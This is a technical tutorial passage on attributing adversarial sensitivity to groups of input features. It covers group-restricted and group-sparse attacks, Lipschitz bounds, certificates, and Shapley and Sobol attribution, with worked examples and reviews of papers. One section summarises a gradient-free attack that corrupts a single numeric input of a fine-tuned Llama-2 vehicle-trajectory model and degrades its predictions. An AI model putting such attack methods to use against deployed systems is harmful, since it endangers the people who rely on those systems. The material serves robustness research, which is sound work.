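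Random starts matter because the margin can be flat around the unchanged input. In the earlier example of a margin containing min(10a, 1) + b at a = 0.2, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 can lower the margin by 2 through a alone. Masked PGD that starts from the unchanged input finds a slope of zero and never moves, so it gives a sensitivity of zero. A random start between −0.3 and 0.3 has a one in three chance of landing on the sloping part, where the attack can find the full drop. The chance that ten random starts all miss it is less than 2%. Gradient masking can also make the attack underestimate sensitivity, and restarts may not help there, so a gradient-free search is a useful check.

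### Attacking a group or everything except it

In the ten-feature example with a margin of 2, an attacker who can change only one group needs a budget of 0.667 under ℓ2, whichever group it is. Under ℓ∞, the attacker needs 0.667 for group A and 0.222 for group B. An attacker who can change both groups needs 0.471 under ℓ2 and 0.167 under ℓ∞.

With two groups, an attacker who can't change one must attack the other, so these figures also measure the value of protecting each group. Under ℓ∞, securing A raises the budget the attacker needs by a third, from 0.167 to 0.222, and securing B quadruples it to 0.667. Under ℓ2, securing either group raises it by 41%.

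In a nonlinear model, "how much can an attacker do through this group?" and "how much would protecting this group help?" can have opposite answers. Suppose the margin is 1 + min(a, b), where features a and b are both zero and each forms its own group. The attacker can flip the prediction by lowering either feature by more than 1, so protecting only one of them doesn't help. Now suppose the margin is 1 + max(a, b). The attacker can't flip the prediction through one group alone at any budget. Because flipping it requires lowering both features, protecting either one is enough to prevent the attack. A small ReLU network can compute either margin exactly.

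Someone who fears that an attacker has taken over one data feed should therefore attack that feed's group alone. Someone choosing which feed to secure should instead leave out each group in turn and attack the rest. Both tests are worth running, because a large difference between their results indicates that the groups are substitutes (as with min) or complements (as with max).

Under ℓ∞, comparing the sum of the group sensitivities with the sensitivity of the whole input also gives a simple test for interactions. If the margin is a sum of separate functions, one per group, the two are exactly equal at a fixed budget, even if the functions are nonlinear. Any difference comes from interactions between groups, and Shapley values are one way to divide it among them.

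### Robustness-S over ranked features

Hsieh and colleagues use both kinds of attack to test explanation methods. They select the top 5% of features in a method's ranking and measure Robustness-S for the selected features and for the rest. They repeat this in steps of 5% up to 45%, then compute the area under each of the two resulting curves. If their two assumptions about important features hold, a good ranking gives a small area when the attacker may change only the top features and a large area when the attacker may change only the rest.

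They measured perturbations in the ℓ2 norm and averaged over 100 random examples per dataset. The table gives the areas for a convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and a ResNet on ImageNet, a large set of photographs:

| Ranking | MNIST, top features (lower is better) | MNIST, the rest (higher is better) | ImageNet, top features (lower is better) | ImageNet, the rest (higher is better) |
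|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 82.8 | 98.0 | 44.0 | 31.6 |
| Plain gradient | 91.7 | 88.0 | 45.5 | 27.1 |
| SHAP | 101.5 | 75.5 | 60.0 | 18.3 |
| One-feature greedy | 171.6 | 83.6 | 58.5 | 21.2 |
| Random order | 193.8 | 64.4 | 56.1 | 18.0 |

Greedy-AS is the paper's own method, and its lead is expected because it searches for the ranking that does best on this test. The plain gradient beat SHAP on both measures in both datasets, and again on a text classifier. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that it does well because it needs no reference value. A simpler reason is that, for a linear margin, the ℓ2 Robustness-S of a set is m/‖g_S‖₂, so ranking features by the size of their slopes gives the best possible order for both attacks. The gradient comes close to Greedy-AS on ImageNet's top features (45.5 against 44.0), which suggests that curvature matters little to the choice of those features.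 It matters more when the attacker has to use the remaining features, where the scores are 27.1 against 31.6.

SHAP's ranking on ImageNet was about as good as a random one. This fits the distinction between contributing to a prediction and being open to attack. But Hsieh and colleagues found SHAP's explanations noisy on ImageNet, so part of the failure may come from poor estimates of the SHAP values rather than from the values themselves.

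The one-feature greedy search starts with an empty set and keeps adding whichever feature lowers Robustness-S most (or, for the other measure, whichever raises the robustness of the remaining features most). When the attacker may change only the top-ranked features, the search does little better than random order on MNIST and slightly worse than random order on ImageNet. Hsieh and colleagues attribute this to interactions between features, since two pixels that look irrelevant separately can matter together. A second cause may be that one pixel alone often can't flip the prediction, which leaves the search with little to guide its first choices.

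Greedy-AS scores features by their average effect in random subsets instead of testing them one at a time. It draws 5,000 random subsets of the unchosen features, measures the robustness objective for each subset added to those already chosen, and fits a linear regression on which features each subset contained. A feature's coefficient estimates the average effect of adding it to a random subset, which is called the Banzhaf value. The method adds the best 5% of features and repeats. Ranking all the features by a single regression gave an area of 83.6 for the top features on MNIST, almost as good as the full method. So most of the improvement over one-feature search on that measure comes from testing features together.

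In the text classifier, each word is a natural group, because the network represents it as a vector of 300 numbers. An attack restricted to one word can change all 300 of its numbers and nothing else. When the attacker could change only the top words, the area was 2.4 for Greedy-AS, 2.9 for the gradient and 7.6 for random order. However, the attack can move a word's vector to a point that corresponds to no word, so these areas measure the network's sensitivity, not what an attacker could do by editing the text.

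The vulnerable features also depend on which wrong class the attacker is targeting. For one handwritten 7, Greedy-AS selected features in the upper left when the target was 9, where extra ink would close a loop, and in the lower right when the target was 2, where a horizontal stroke would make the digit look like a 2. In a multiclass model, the same group can therefore be harmless for one target and decisive for another, and an untargeted attack shows only the features that matter for the easiest target.

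### Attacks that choose the groups themselves

With 19 measurements per patient, as in Sun and colleagues' hospital records, one can attack every group separately and all 171 pairs. An image contains far too many possible regions to attack each one. Group-sparse attacks instead search for a few groups that are enough to change the prediction.

*Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) writes the problem for a fixed partition as

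minimize f(x + δ) + λ‖δ‖₂,₀, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where f is a loss that falls as the attack nears its goal. The term ‖δ‖₂,₀ counts the groups that contain any change at all, and λ sets the price of using another group. Since the groups don't overlap, each step of the algorithm splits into one small problem per group. In effect, the algorithm keeps a group's change if the change is worth more than λ and resets it to zero otherwise.

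In the ten-feature example, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 can lower the margin by 0.6 through group A and by 1.8 through group B, so the attack needs both groups to overcome a margin of 2. At 0.25, only group B is enough by itself. At 0.7, either group is enough, and the number of groups changed no longer distinguishes them. The groups that the attack chooses are therefore sufficient, but the others may be sufficient too. Running the attack again with the chosen groups frozen will reveal any substitutes.

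*Structured Adversarial Attack* (2018) presents StrAttack, an early attack of this type that penalizes the number of image regions it changes. *GSE* (Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta, 2025) lets the regions form during the search. Its attack begins with a penalty that favours changing few pixels. After each step, it reduces the penalty on pixels near those already changed, so that isolated changes grow into patches. It then freezes the pixels outside these patches and looks for the smallest damaging change inside them. This second phase is a group-restricted attack on a group found in the first.

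GSE and StrAttack both succeeded on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 images tested. GSE changed 42 of the 1,024 pixels on average, in 1.7 connected clusters, while StrAttack changed 118 pixels in 7.5 clusters. On an ImageNet ResNet50, GSE changed 1,629 pixels and StrAttack 7,265. Against an adversarially trained ResNet50, GSE succeeded on 98.5% of the images but changed 14,246 pixels, and the ℓ2 size of its changes rose from 1.5 to 13.9. Sadiku and colleagues take the high success rate as a sign that robust models struggle against such attacks. But adversarial training also seems to have made the attack much harder, since both the number of changed pixels and the ℓ2 size of the changes grew roughly ninefold.

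Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, allow groups to overlap, so this is one case where the groups don't form a partition. Their attack, ATOS, slides a square window across the image and treats every position of the window as a group. Counting changed groups is hard to optimize because the count jumps from 0 to 1, so they replace it with a smooth penalty:

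Σ [1 − exp(−‖δ_G‖² / 2σ²)], summed over all groups G.

A group adds nothing to the penalty if it is unchanged, and nearly 1 if its change is large compared with σ. The attack starts with σ large enough to make the penalty convex, then shrinks σ until the penalty approaches the number of changed groups.

The changes clump together because the windows overlap. With 4×4 windows at every position, changing one pixel well inside the image affects 16 windows. Also changing the pixel next to it raises the total to 20, while changing a distant pixel instead raises it to 32. The penalty therefore favours contiguous patches without anyone specifying where they should be.

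Heshmati and colleagues compared ATOS with GSE on three networks, once with any wrong class allowed and once with the hardest target class. ATOS changed fewer 8×8 blocks in all six comparisons, but fewer pixels in only three. On a vision transformer with any wrong class allowed, ATOS changed 860 pixels and GSE changed 374. Which attack is sparser depends on whether one counts blocks or pixels, and an attack usually does best on the measure closest to its own penalty. Tuning also affects the results, since GSE succeeded on 98.6% of CIFAR-10 images in these tests and on all of them in its own paper, though that paper used a different network.

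They also noticed that on the transformer, which processes an image in square patches, the changed pixels tended to follow the patch grid even when the attack had no groups built in. That is a reason to consider the model's own divisions of the input when choosing groups.

Both papers rate their attacks by an "interpretability score", the fraction of the perturbation's ℓ2 size that falls on the most salient features. Sadiku and colleagues found higher scores for group-sparse attacks than for attacks that only limit the number of changed pixels, and the highest for GSE. But saliency is computed from the gradients of the class scores, so the interpretability score measures whether an attack changes the inputs that a gradient method would pick. A high score is good evidence that the attack and the gradient method agree, but it gives no independent evidence that the model relies on those regions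 or that a person would find them meaningful.

### Changing one feature at a time

The simplest group contains one feature. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats*, attacked a Llama-2-13B model that they had fine-tuned to predict where a car will go, using highD, a set of recorded highway trajectories. The prompt describes the car's motion and the nearest vehicles in up to eight directions. The model outputs the car's positions over the next four seconds and whether it will keep its lane, move left or move right.

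The attacker may corrupt a single kinematic feature of the surrounding vehicles, such as lateral velocity, for instance by tampering with messages between vehicles. The model receives the numbers as text, which makes ordinary gradient attacks hard to apply. Wang and Liu instead used differential evolution, a gradient-free search that needs only the model's outputs and that Roy and colleagues used on the heat-exchanger models. The error in predicted position rose by 29%, and the F1 score for lane changes, which balances missed manoeuvres against false alarms, fell by 12%. A version of the model fine-tuned to explain its reasoning before answering was less affected by the attack.

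Such a study shows that corrupting one value can do substantial damage, and repeating it for each feature gives a ranking. However, the ranking applies only to an attacker who can change one value. In the ten-feature example, it ranks A above B by three to one, and would do so even if B had 900 features instead of nine. Under an ℓ∞ budget, however, B is the more sensitive group.

One-feature attacks also miss combinations. With a margin of 1 + max(a, b), testing a and b separately finds nothing, although changing both flips the prediction. Something similar could happen with traffic data if a model cross-checked a neighbour's speed against its distance, because a false speed might have little effect unless the distance was changed to match. Testing all pairs would reveal this case, and attacking all of the vehicle's features as one group would reveal any combination of them.

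### Upper bounds from per-group Lipschitz constants

Since an attack gives only a lower bound on sensitivity, ruling out a better attack takes a bound from the other side. A Lipschitz constant provides one. For a group G, let L_G be the smallest number such that changing only the features in G by δ can never change the margin by more than L_G‖δ‖, whatever the input. Then

fall found by an attack ≤ S(G; x, ε) ≤ ε·L_G,

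and no change to G smaller than m(x)/L_G can flip the prediction. For a differentiable margin, L_G is the largest value that the gradient score ‖g_G‖_q takes at any input.

Existing methods for bounding the Lipschitz constant of a whole network also give per-group constants if the features outside G are scaled by a factor κ between 0 and 1. This means multiplying those features' columns in the first weight matrix by κ. Smaller values of κ give less weight to changes outside G. At κ = 1 the calculation gives the constant of the whole network, and at κ = 0 it gives L_G. Scaling a feature's column to zero can also exclude features for which a small change has no meaning, such as a country code.

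Under ℓ2, the constant for two separate groups together is at least the larger of their two constants and at most the square root of the sum of their squares. The ten-feature example reaches this upper limit because its slopes are the same everywhere. L_A and L_B are both 3, and the constant for the whole input is √18 ≈ 4.24. If a network is steep in one group at some inputs and in the other group at other inputs, the joint constant will be smaller than the limit.

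Computing L_G exactly is NP-hard, so in practice people use an upper bound. The bound that takes the least computation is the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices, where a matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. This bound is valid because ReLU and most other common activations never increase the distance between two points. However, restricting the calculation to a group changes only the first matrix, and every later layer contributes the same factor for all groups. The bound therefore ranks groups by the first layer alone, regardless of how later layers process each group's signal.

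A network that computes 0.1·ReLU(10a) + ReLU(b) has a largest slope of 1 with respect to each feature. The first layer multiplies a by 10 and b by 1, and the second layer's weights, 0.1 and 1, have a norm of about 1.005. The product bound is therefore about 10.05 for a and 1.005 for b. The bound for a is ten times the bound for b, even though the network is equally sensitive to both.

Semidefinite programming gives tighter bounds. It searches for the smallest constant consistent with every activation having a slope between 0 and 1, treating all the layers at once. For this small network it recovers the correct value of 1 for both features. But the computation grows quickly with the number of units, and the standard version handles only ℓ2. Product bounds remain quick to compute for large networks but get looser with depth. If the product overstates the stretching by a factor of 2 at each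 of ten layers, the final bound is about a thousand times too high.

Even an exact Lipschitz constant can greatly overestimate the sensitivity at a particular input, because the steepest slope may lie somewhere else. For the margin min(10a, 1) + b at a = 0.2, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the gradient score for a is 0, the true sensitivity is 2 and the Lipschitz bound is 3. For b, all three are 0.3. The bound corrects the gradient's error for a, with a fairly modest overestimate. At a budget of 0.05, the attacker can't leave the flat region, so the true sensitivity to a is 0, but the bound is still 0.5. A local constant, which covers only inputs within the budget of x, gives 0 here, but it has to be computed separately for every input and budget.

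Combining attacks with upper bounds can establish which group is more sensitive when neither is enough alone. If an attack through one group lowers the margin by more than the upper bound for another group, the first group is certainly more sensitive at that input and budget. In this example, at a budget of 0.3, an attack through a lowers the margin by 2 and no attack through b can lower it by more than 0.3, so a is more sensitive. If the intervals between each group's attack result and its upper bound overlap, the order remains unknown. For large networks with loose bounds, the intervals usually overlap unless the groups differ greatly in sensitivity.

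### Certificates with a different radius for each group

A robustness certificate proves that no change within some region around an input can flip the prediction. The region is usually a ball, with the same radius in every direction. One very sensitive group keeps that radius small, so the certificate doesn't show how far the other groups can change without flipping the prediction. An anisotropic certificate allows the region to extend further in some directions than in others.

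Per-group Lipschitz constants give such a certificate directly. Changing the groups one after another lowers the margin by at most L_G‖δ_G‖ each time, so the prediction is safe whenever

Σ L_G‖δ_G‖ < m(x), summed over all groups.

In the ten-feature example under ℓ2, this region extends to 0.667 when the attacker changes only A or only B, and to 0.471 when the attacker splits the change equally between them. The ordinary certificate is a ball of radius 0.471 inside this region. The anisotropic region's advantage over the ball is much larger when the groups have different constants. With constants of 10 and 0.1 for the two groups and a margin of 2, the ball has a radius of about 0.2, while the second group can change by up to 20 within the anisotropic region if the first stays fixed.

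Randomized smoothing can handle networks too large for useful Lipschitz bounds. It adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and predicts the class the network outputs most often. If that class has probability p under noise with standard deviation σ, no perturbation with ℓ2 norm below σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can change the prediction, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Using a different σ for each group changes the certified region from a ball to an ellipsoid. With p = 0.99, σ = 0.1 for one group and σ = 0.5 for another, the smoothed model tolerates changes of up to 0.23 in the first group alone and 1.16 in the second alone.

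Those two radii don't rank the groups by sensitivity, because their ratio is just the ratio of the noise levels the tester chose. The tester can rank the groups by raising the noise on one at a time and measuring how quickly p falls. If noise of 0.5 on the first group eliminates the majority but the same noise on the second does not, the smoothed model is more sensitive to the first. Both the guarantee and the ranking apply only to the smoothed model, and the original network's prediction may still change under a much smaller perturbation.

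## How can credit be divided when groups act together?

The falls in margin from attacking each group separately need not add up to the fall from attacking all the groups at once. Their sum can be larger than the joint fall because the groups share a budget when attacked together, or smaller because some damage requires changing several groups together. Dividing the joint fall among the groups therefore requires a rule for allocating the difference.

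### The Shapley value over groups

The usual rule comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a coalition's winnings among its players. Here the players are groups of features. The value v(T) of a set T of groups is the largest fall in margin that an attacker can cause by changing only those groups, so v is zero for the empty set.

Suppose the attacker gains access to the groups one at a time. Each new group raises the possible fall by some amount, which depends on the groups the attacker already has. A group's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders:

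φ_G = Σ [ |T|! (g − |T| − 1)! / g! ] · [ v(T ∪ {G}) − v(T) ].

The sum runs over every set T of the other groups, and g is the number of groups. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the groups in T come before G. Two groups have only two orders, so the formula becomes

φ_A = ½ [ v(A) + v(A, B) − v(B) ].

In other words, each group gets its separate gain plus half the difference between the joint gain and the sum of the separate gains.

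The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions, known as its axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the gain from attacking all the groups.
- Symmetry: two groups that always add the same amount get the same value.
- Null player: a group that never adds anything gets zero.
- Linearity: if a value function is the sum of two others, its Shapley values are the sums of theirs.

Because Shapley values are linear in v, averaging them over many inputs gives the same result as dividing the average attack gain among the groups. The axioms don't determine what v should measure, and most of the disagreements below come from that choice.

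Every non-empty set of groups needs its own attack, so the computation grows quickly with the number of groups. Two groups need 3 attacks per input, eight need 255, and the 19 measurements in Sun and colleagues' hospital records would need 524,287. Grouping still takes far less computation than scoring single features. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) calculate in *groupShapley* that putting 50 features into five groups reduces the number of terms in the formula by a factor of more than 10¹³. When there are too many groups for an exact calculation, one can average over a random sample of orderings of the groups, and each ordering takes one attack per group.

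The true Shapley value of an attack gain is never negative, because an attacker who is allowed to perturb another group can leave it unchanged. Measured values can still be negative, because they are computed from differences between attacks that may each have missed the best perturbation. They stay nonnegative if each attack starts from the best perturbation found for any subset of its groups and keeps that perturbation unless it finds a better one.

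### Dividing the attack gain in the ten-feature example

The table gives the falls in margin and the Shapley values, all as multiples of ε:

| Budget | A alone | B alone | Both | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 3 | 9 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| ℓ2 | 3 | 3 | 4.243 | 2.121 | 2.121 |
| ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Under ℓ∞, the groups don't compete for the budget, so no credit has to be divided between them. Under ℓ1, B's gradient share is zero, but its Shapley value is 0.5ε. This credit comes from the order in which the attacker reaches B first and can lower the margin by ε. The Shapley value therefore suits a defender who doesn't know which groups an attacker will reach. If the attacker can certainly reach every group, the gradient share describes the attack better.

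Under ℓ2, both methods give each group half the credit only because the groups' separate gains are equal. If those gains were 3ε and 4ε, the joint gain would be 5ε. The gradient shares would then be 36% and 64%, while the Shapley values would be 2ε and 3ε, or 40% and 60%.

The division also changes if v is 1 when the attacker can flip the prediction and 0 otherwise. With a margin of 2, an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.2 needs both groups, so each gets a Shapley value of ½, although B provides three quarters of the fall in margin. At a budget of 0.25, B is enough alone and A's credit drops to 0. At 0.7, either group is enough alone and A's credit returns to ½. A's share of the fall stays at a quarter throughout. The fall in margin is better for ranking groups, because small changes in the budget don't greatly change the result.

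The Shapley value doesn't show whether an attack must change both a and b or only one of them, which matters for defence. If both are zero and the ℓ∞ budget is ε, each gets ½ε whether the margin is 1 + max(a, b) or 1 + min(a, b). But protecting one of them stops the attack only in the max case, where the attacker has to lower both. Reports of Shapley values should therefore also give the attacker's gain from changing each alone and from changing both together.

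### Dividing the size of the attack instead

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, divided each image into an 8×8 grid of regions and attacked random sets of regions. They instead defined a set's value as the size of the smallest perturbation they could find that produced a chosen wrong class. A region's Shapley value was its average effect on this size.

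This creates a problem when the attacker may change no region, because the required perturbation is then infinite. Wang and colleagues added a narrow border to the image and let the attacker change the border when every region was frozen. The total to be divided therefore depends on how easily an attacker can fool the network by changing a border that the original image doesn't have. They found that the border's width had little effect on the regional scores, which is reassuring about the ranking. Measuring the fall in margin at a fixed budget avoids the problem, because the fall is zero when the attacker can change nothing.

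They then compared ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks on three networks and four image datasets. They rescaled each map of scores to run from 0 to 1 and measured how much the maps overlapped. An overlap of 1 means the maps are identical, and two unrelated maps with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would overlap by about 0.5. The regional Shapley values for the two attacks overlapped by 0.68 to 0.76, while the sizes of the perturbations in each region overlapped by 0.47 to 0.67. An ℓ∞ attack tends to change every pixel by a similar amount, so the size of the change is a poor guide to where the network is sensitive.

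The norms agreed in these comparisons, though each used only ten images. In the ten-feature example, the choice of norm changes the division completely. This difference is probably because Wang and colleagues' regions all have the same number of pixels, while group B has nine times as many features as group A.

In the second half of the paper, they computed a single attack on the whole image and divided its effect among the perturbed pixels. They defined the value of a set of pixels as the effect of keeping only the perturbation to those pixels. This takes far less computation because it needs no new attacks, but it can miss features that the attack could have used equally well, as Sun and colleagues' scores can.

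### Frequency bands

Groups can be bands of frequencies instead of sets of pixels. A Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns, from gradual changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine texture (high frequencies). In *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2024) split the frequencies into eight bands and used Shapley values to divide a network's performance among them, a method they call I-ASIDE.

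To find the value of a set of bands T, they set all the other bands to zero, converted the result back to an image and gave it to the network. The value is

v(T) = average log Q(correct class | only the bands in T) − average log Q(correct class | no bands),

where Q is the probability that the network assigns. This measures how much the bands in T reduce the cross-entropy loss, which Luo and colleagues interpret as the information about the label that the network uses from those bands. Eight bands give 256 filtered versions of each image, and a sample of 200 images was enough for their estimates.

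They applied the method to ImageNet models, including convolutional networks such as AlexNet, ResNet and EfficientNet, and vision transformers such as ViT and Swin. Unlike trained networks, networks with random weights used all the bands about equally. The transformers relied more on low frequencies than most of the convolutional networks did. In a separate experiment, networks trained with a larger share of randomly assigned labels used the bands more evenly.

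Luo and colleagues also turned each profile into a single robustness score that gives low frequencies more weight. The score correlated with the networks' errors on corrupted images and with the change in their predictions under two gradient attacks, PGD and the one-step FGSM. However, they chose the weights that gave the best correlation with robustness, so some of this agreement comes from fitting. The score measures how far a profile is from flat in either direction, so a network that relied heavily on high frequencies could also score well.

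A bigger limitation for adversarial attribution is that the value function doesn't involve an attack. The profile shows which frequency bands the network uses to classify images correctly. Treating it as a profile of robustness requires assuming that high frequencies are the fragile ones. Luo and colleagues give two reasons to believe this. First, the energy of natural images falls steeply with frequency while that of many perturbations does not, so these perturbations overwhelm fine detail first. Second, a ResNet-18 trained on only the low frequencies of images withstood random noise better than one trained on only the high frequencies. But Luo and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on low frequencies can also fool networks. A network that gets most of its accuracy from low frequencies might be especially exposed to such attacks.

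One could measure each band's adversarial sensitivity directly by deleting the forbidden bands from the perturbation at every PGD step and using the drop in margin as v. An ℓ2 budget would be easy to enforce, because the Fourier transform preserves ℓ2 distances up to a constant. An ℓ∞ budget would be harder to enforce, because clipping individual pixels puts some of the perturbation back into the forbidden bands.

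### Interactions among many pixels

An attack may work mainly through combinations of features, in which case no single group is responsible for much of the damage. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*, measured how large these combinations are. They divided each image into grid cells and defined the interaction between cells i and j, when a set S of other cells is visible, as

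Δ = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S).

Here v is the log probability of the correct class when every cell outside the set takes its average value across images. The interaction is positive if the two cells contribute more together than separately. The interaction's order is the number of cells in S, so a high-order interaction depends on most of the image being visible. For each order, Ren and colleagues averaged Δ over images, pairs of cells and random sets of that size.

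Ren and colleagues compared ordinary images with images altered by ℓ∞ PGD attacks, using six kinds of ImageNet network and one network for 3D shapes. In a standard ResNet-18, interactions measured with less than half the image visible fell only a little. With 95% visible, the average interaction fell from 0.01 to −0.059. These high-order interactions have less weight in the network's output, since the weight of an interaction of order m in an image of n cells is proportional to n − 1 − m. Even after applying these weights, they found that attacks on standard networks worked mainly through high-order interactions. In adversarially trained networks, low and middle orders accounted for more of the effect.

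Part of this result follows from the measurement method. When few cells are visible, the average values have replaced most of the perturbation, so the ordinary and attacked images are nearly identical and low-order interactions can change little. Ren and colleagues make a similar argument in their theoretical explanation, where high-order interactions are affected more because they depend on more perturbed pixels. Repeating the measurement with random noise of the same size would show how much of the pattern is specific to attacks. But the method can't explain the whole pattern, since standard and adversarially trained networks gave different results under the same procedure.

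Ren and colleagues also tested whether removing high-order interactions undoes an attack. Replacing a random 20% of the pixels in attacked images with the average of their surroundings restored the correct class for 36% to 46% of the images on three standard networks. Masking a single square covering 25% of the pixels restored it for only 7% to 11%. This fits their explanation, because they show that random removal mainly damages high-order interactions. It also fits the frequency explanation, because replacing scattered pixels with local averages blurs fine detail. They found that high-order interactions distinguished attacked images from ordinary ones better than frequency content did. This is some evidence for their explanation, though an attack could well exploit both.

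### Representing an absent group

I-ASIDE and the interaction measure both have to replace the parts of the image they remove. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) compares three common ways to do this: using fixed baseline values, drawing values from the data regardless of the features that remain, and drawing values that are plausible given those features. For I-ASIDE, Luo and colleagues found similar profiles whether they replaced a band with zeros, random noise or the same band from another image. This is useful evidence for frequency bands, but the similarity may not hold for other groups of features.

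Scores computed by drawing plausible values can miss differences in vulnerability to attack. Lin and colleagues show that two models with the same predictions on all realistic inputs get the same scores under this approach, even if they behave differently on other inputs. This may be desirable for explaining ordinary predictions, but an attacker can often use unrealistic inputs. One model could therefore be much more vulnerable through a group than the other, even though their scores are the same.

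Attack gain can be computed without replacement values, because an absent group keeps its current values and the attacker can't change it. The same thing happens when a defender secures the group.

Lin and colleagues also treat the Shapley value as one of several ways to combine the results for different sets. Leave-one-out measures only how much the gain falls when the attacker can no longer change a group. Under ℓ1 it gives 2ε to A and nothing to B, leaving a third of the joint gain unassigned. The Banzhaf value, which Hsieh and colleagues' Greedy-AS method estimates, gives every set of other groups equal weight. It equals the Shapley value when there are two groups, but with more groups it need not add up to the joint gain. For a margin of 1 + max(a, b, c), it gives each feature ¼ε, a total of ¾ε, while the Shapley value gives each ⅓ε and so accounts for the full joint gain of ε.

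### Merging and splitting groups

A group's Shapley value can differ from the sum of its members' Shapley values. Under ℓ2, if each feature in the ten-feature example is a separate player, x₁ gets 1.72ε and the other nine get 0.28ε each, or 2.52ε together. If the players are instead the groups A and B, each gets 2.12ε. Under ℓ1, the members' values sum to 2.1ε for A and 0.9ε for B, but the groups get 2.5ε and 0.5ε when they are the players. The two methods agree only under ℓ∞.

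Splitting group B into nine separate players also changes group A's value. If a hospital listed one supplier's data as nine sources instead of one, another supplier's score could fall even though the model and the attacker stayed the same. Scoring B as one group is right if a single break-in exposes all nine features, but the features should be separate players if each requires its own break-in.

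Jullum and colleagues compared group scores with summed feature scores for ordinary predictions. They proved that the two are equal if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per group, and the groups are statistically independent. Interactions between groups can make the scores differ, but *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot (2021)* shows that interactions between just two features cancel out in the comparison. Both methods divide such an interaction equally between the two features' groups. The scores can differ when three features interact. For example, if the margin is 1 + max(a, b, c), a and b together receive ⅔ε as separate players but ½ε as one group.

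Jullum and colleagues' simulations only partly fit this. With independent features, adding products of two features from different groups to a linear model made no difference, as expected. But a model with more complicated two-feature terms showed a large difference, even though each term should again divide equally. Jullum and colleagues estimated the scores from random draws, so this difference may be due to sampling error and is weak evidence that two-feature interactions matter.

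The difference between a merged group's value and the total of its members' values can also help to find groups. Wang and colleagues repeatedly merged neighbouring blocks of perturbed pixels when this difference was large, forming components whose pixels work together. These components often didn't match recognizable parts of the image. In adversarially trained networks, 79% to 90% of them lay mainly on the object, compared with 56% to 69% in standard networks. Like other groups found by search, each component applies only to the input it was found in.

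For tabular data, how a feature is encoded can matter as much as how features are grouped. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept an income model fixed and changed only how they represented its inputs when computing SHAP scores. For one person, replacing exact age with 12 age ranges moved age from the most important feature to the fifth. Putting White people in the same category as either Asian or Black people could reduce the importance of race to almost zero. They warn that a company could use such choices to hide discrimination. Attack gain is less open to this manipulation if the threat model specifies changes to the original record, such as altering an age by up to two years, because relabelling the ages for the explanation then doesn't change what the attacker may do or how the model responds.

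## How does variance-based attribution work, and when does it disagree with gradients?

Variance-based attribution varies a model's inputs at random and gives each group of features a share of the resulting variance in the output. Engineers use it to find which uncertain quantities matter most in a simulation, such as a flood model, and call the field global sensitivity analysis. Its standard scores, the Sobol indices, describe average behaviour without an attacker. They match gradient scores exactly on some models and rank the feature groups in the opposite order on others.

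### Splitting the variance among groups

Let f be the model's output, for example the margin, and suppose the groups are statistically independent of one another. The Hoeffding-Sobol decomposition writes f as a constant plus one term for each set of groups:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ f_G(x_G) + Σ f_GH(x_G, x_H) + …

The constant f₀ is the average output. Every other term contains what the smaller terms leave unexplained:

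f_G(x_G) = E[f | x_G] − f₀

f_GH(x_G, x_H) = E[f | x_G, x_H] − f_G(x_G) − f_H(x_H) − f₀

Here E[f | x_G] is the average output when G's values stay fixed and everything else varies. The term f_G is the effect of G alone, and f_GH is the joint effect of G and H beyond their separate effects.

Each term averages to zero over any group it depends on. For any two different terms, at least one depends on a group that the other does not. Averaging their product over that group gives zero, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of f. This requires the groups to be independent. When they are correlated, Shapley effects are a common substitute, and they divide the variance among the groups using Shapley's rule.

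A group gets two scores from the decomposition. The closed Sobol index is the fraction of the variance explained by knowing the group's values:

S_G = Var(E[f | x_G]) / Var(f).

The total Sobol index is the fraction that remains, on average, when everything except the group is known. Writing −G for all the features outside G,

T_G = E[Var(f | x₋G)] / Var(f) = 1 − S₋G.

The total index includes all interactions between G and other groups, while the closed index leaves them out. The closed indices of a partition therefore add up to at most 1, and the total indices to at least 1. In the ten-feature example, x₁ contributes a variance of 9 and the nine features in B contribute 1 each. The two groups don't interact, so each has a closed and total index of one half. If the margin is instead 3 + ab, with a and b independent standard normal features, knowing only a or only b doesn't change the average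 margin, so each feature has a closed index of 0 and a total index of 1.

The names vary between papers. *Fast pick-freeze estimation of Sobol' sensitivity maps using basis expansions* (2024) distinguishes the closed index of a set from its first-order index, which counts only the term involving every member of the set. For f = a + b + ab with the same two features, the set {a, b} has a closed index of 1 and a first-order index of 1/3. The closed index is the relevant one for attributing variance to groups, because it includes all the variance a group produces by itself.

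### Estimating the indices by sampling

The usual estimators compare outputs for inputs that share some groups' values and differ in the rest. With g groups, Jansen's version works as follows:

1. Draw N random inputs P₁, …, P_N, and a second independent set Q₁, …, Q_N.
2. Run the model on both sets.
3. For each group G, copy every Pⱼ and replace G's values with those from Qⱼ. Call the result Rⱼ, and run the model on it.
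4. Estimate the variance V of the output from the first set.
5. Estimate the total index as T_G ≈ Σ [f(Pⱼ) − f(Rⱼ)]² / 2NV.
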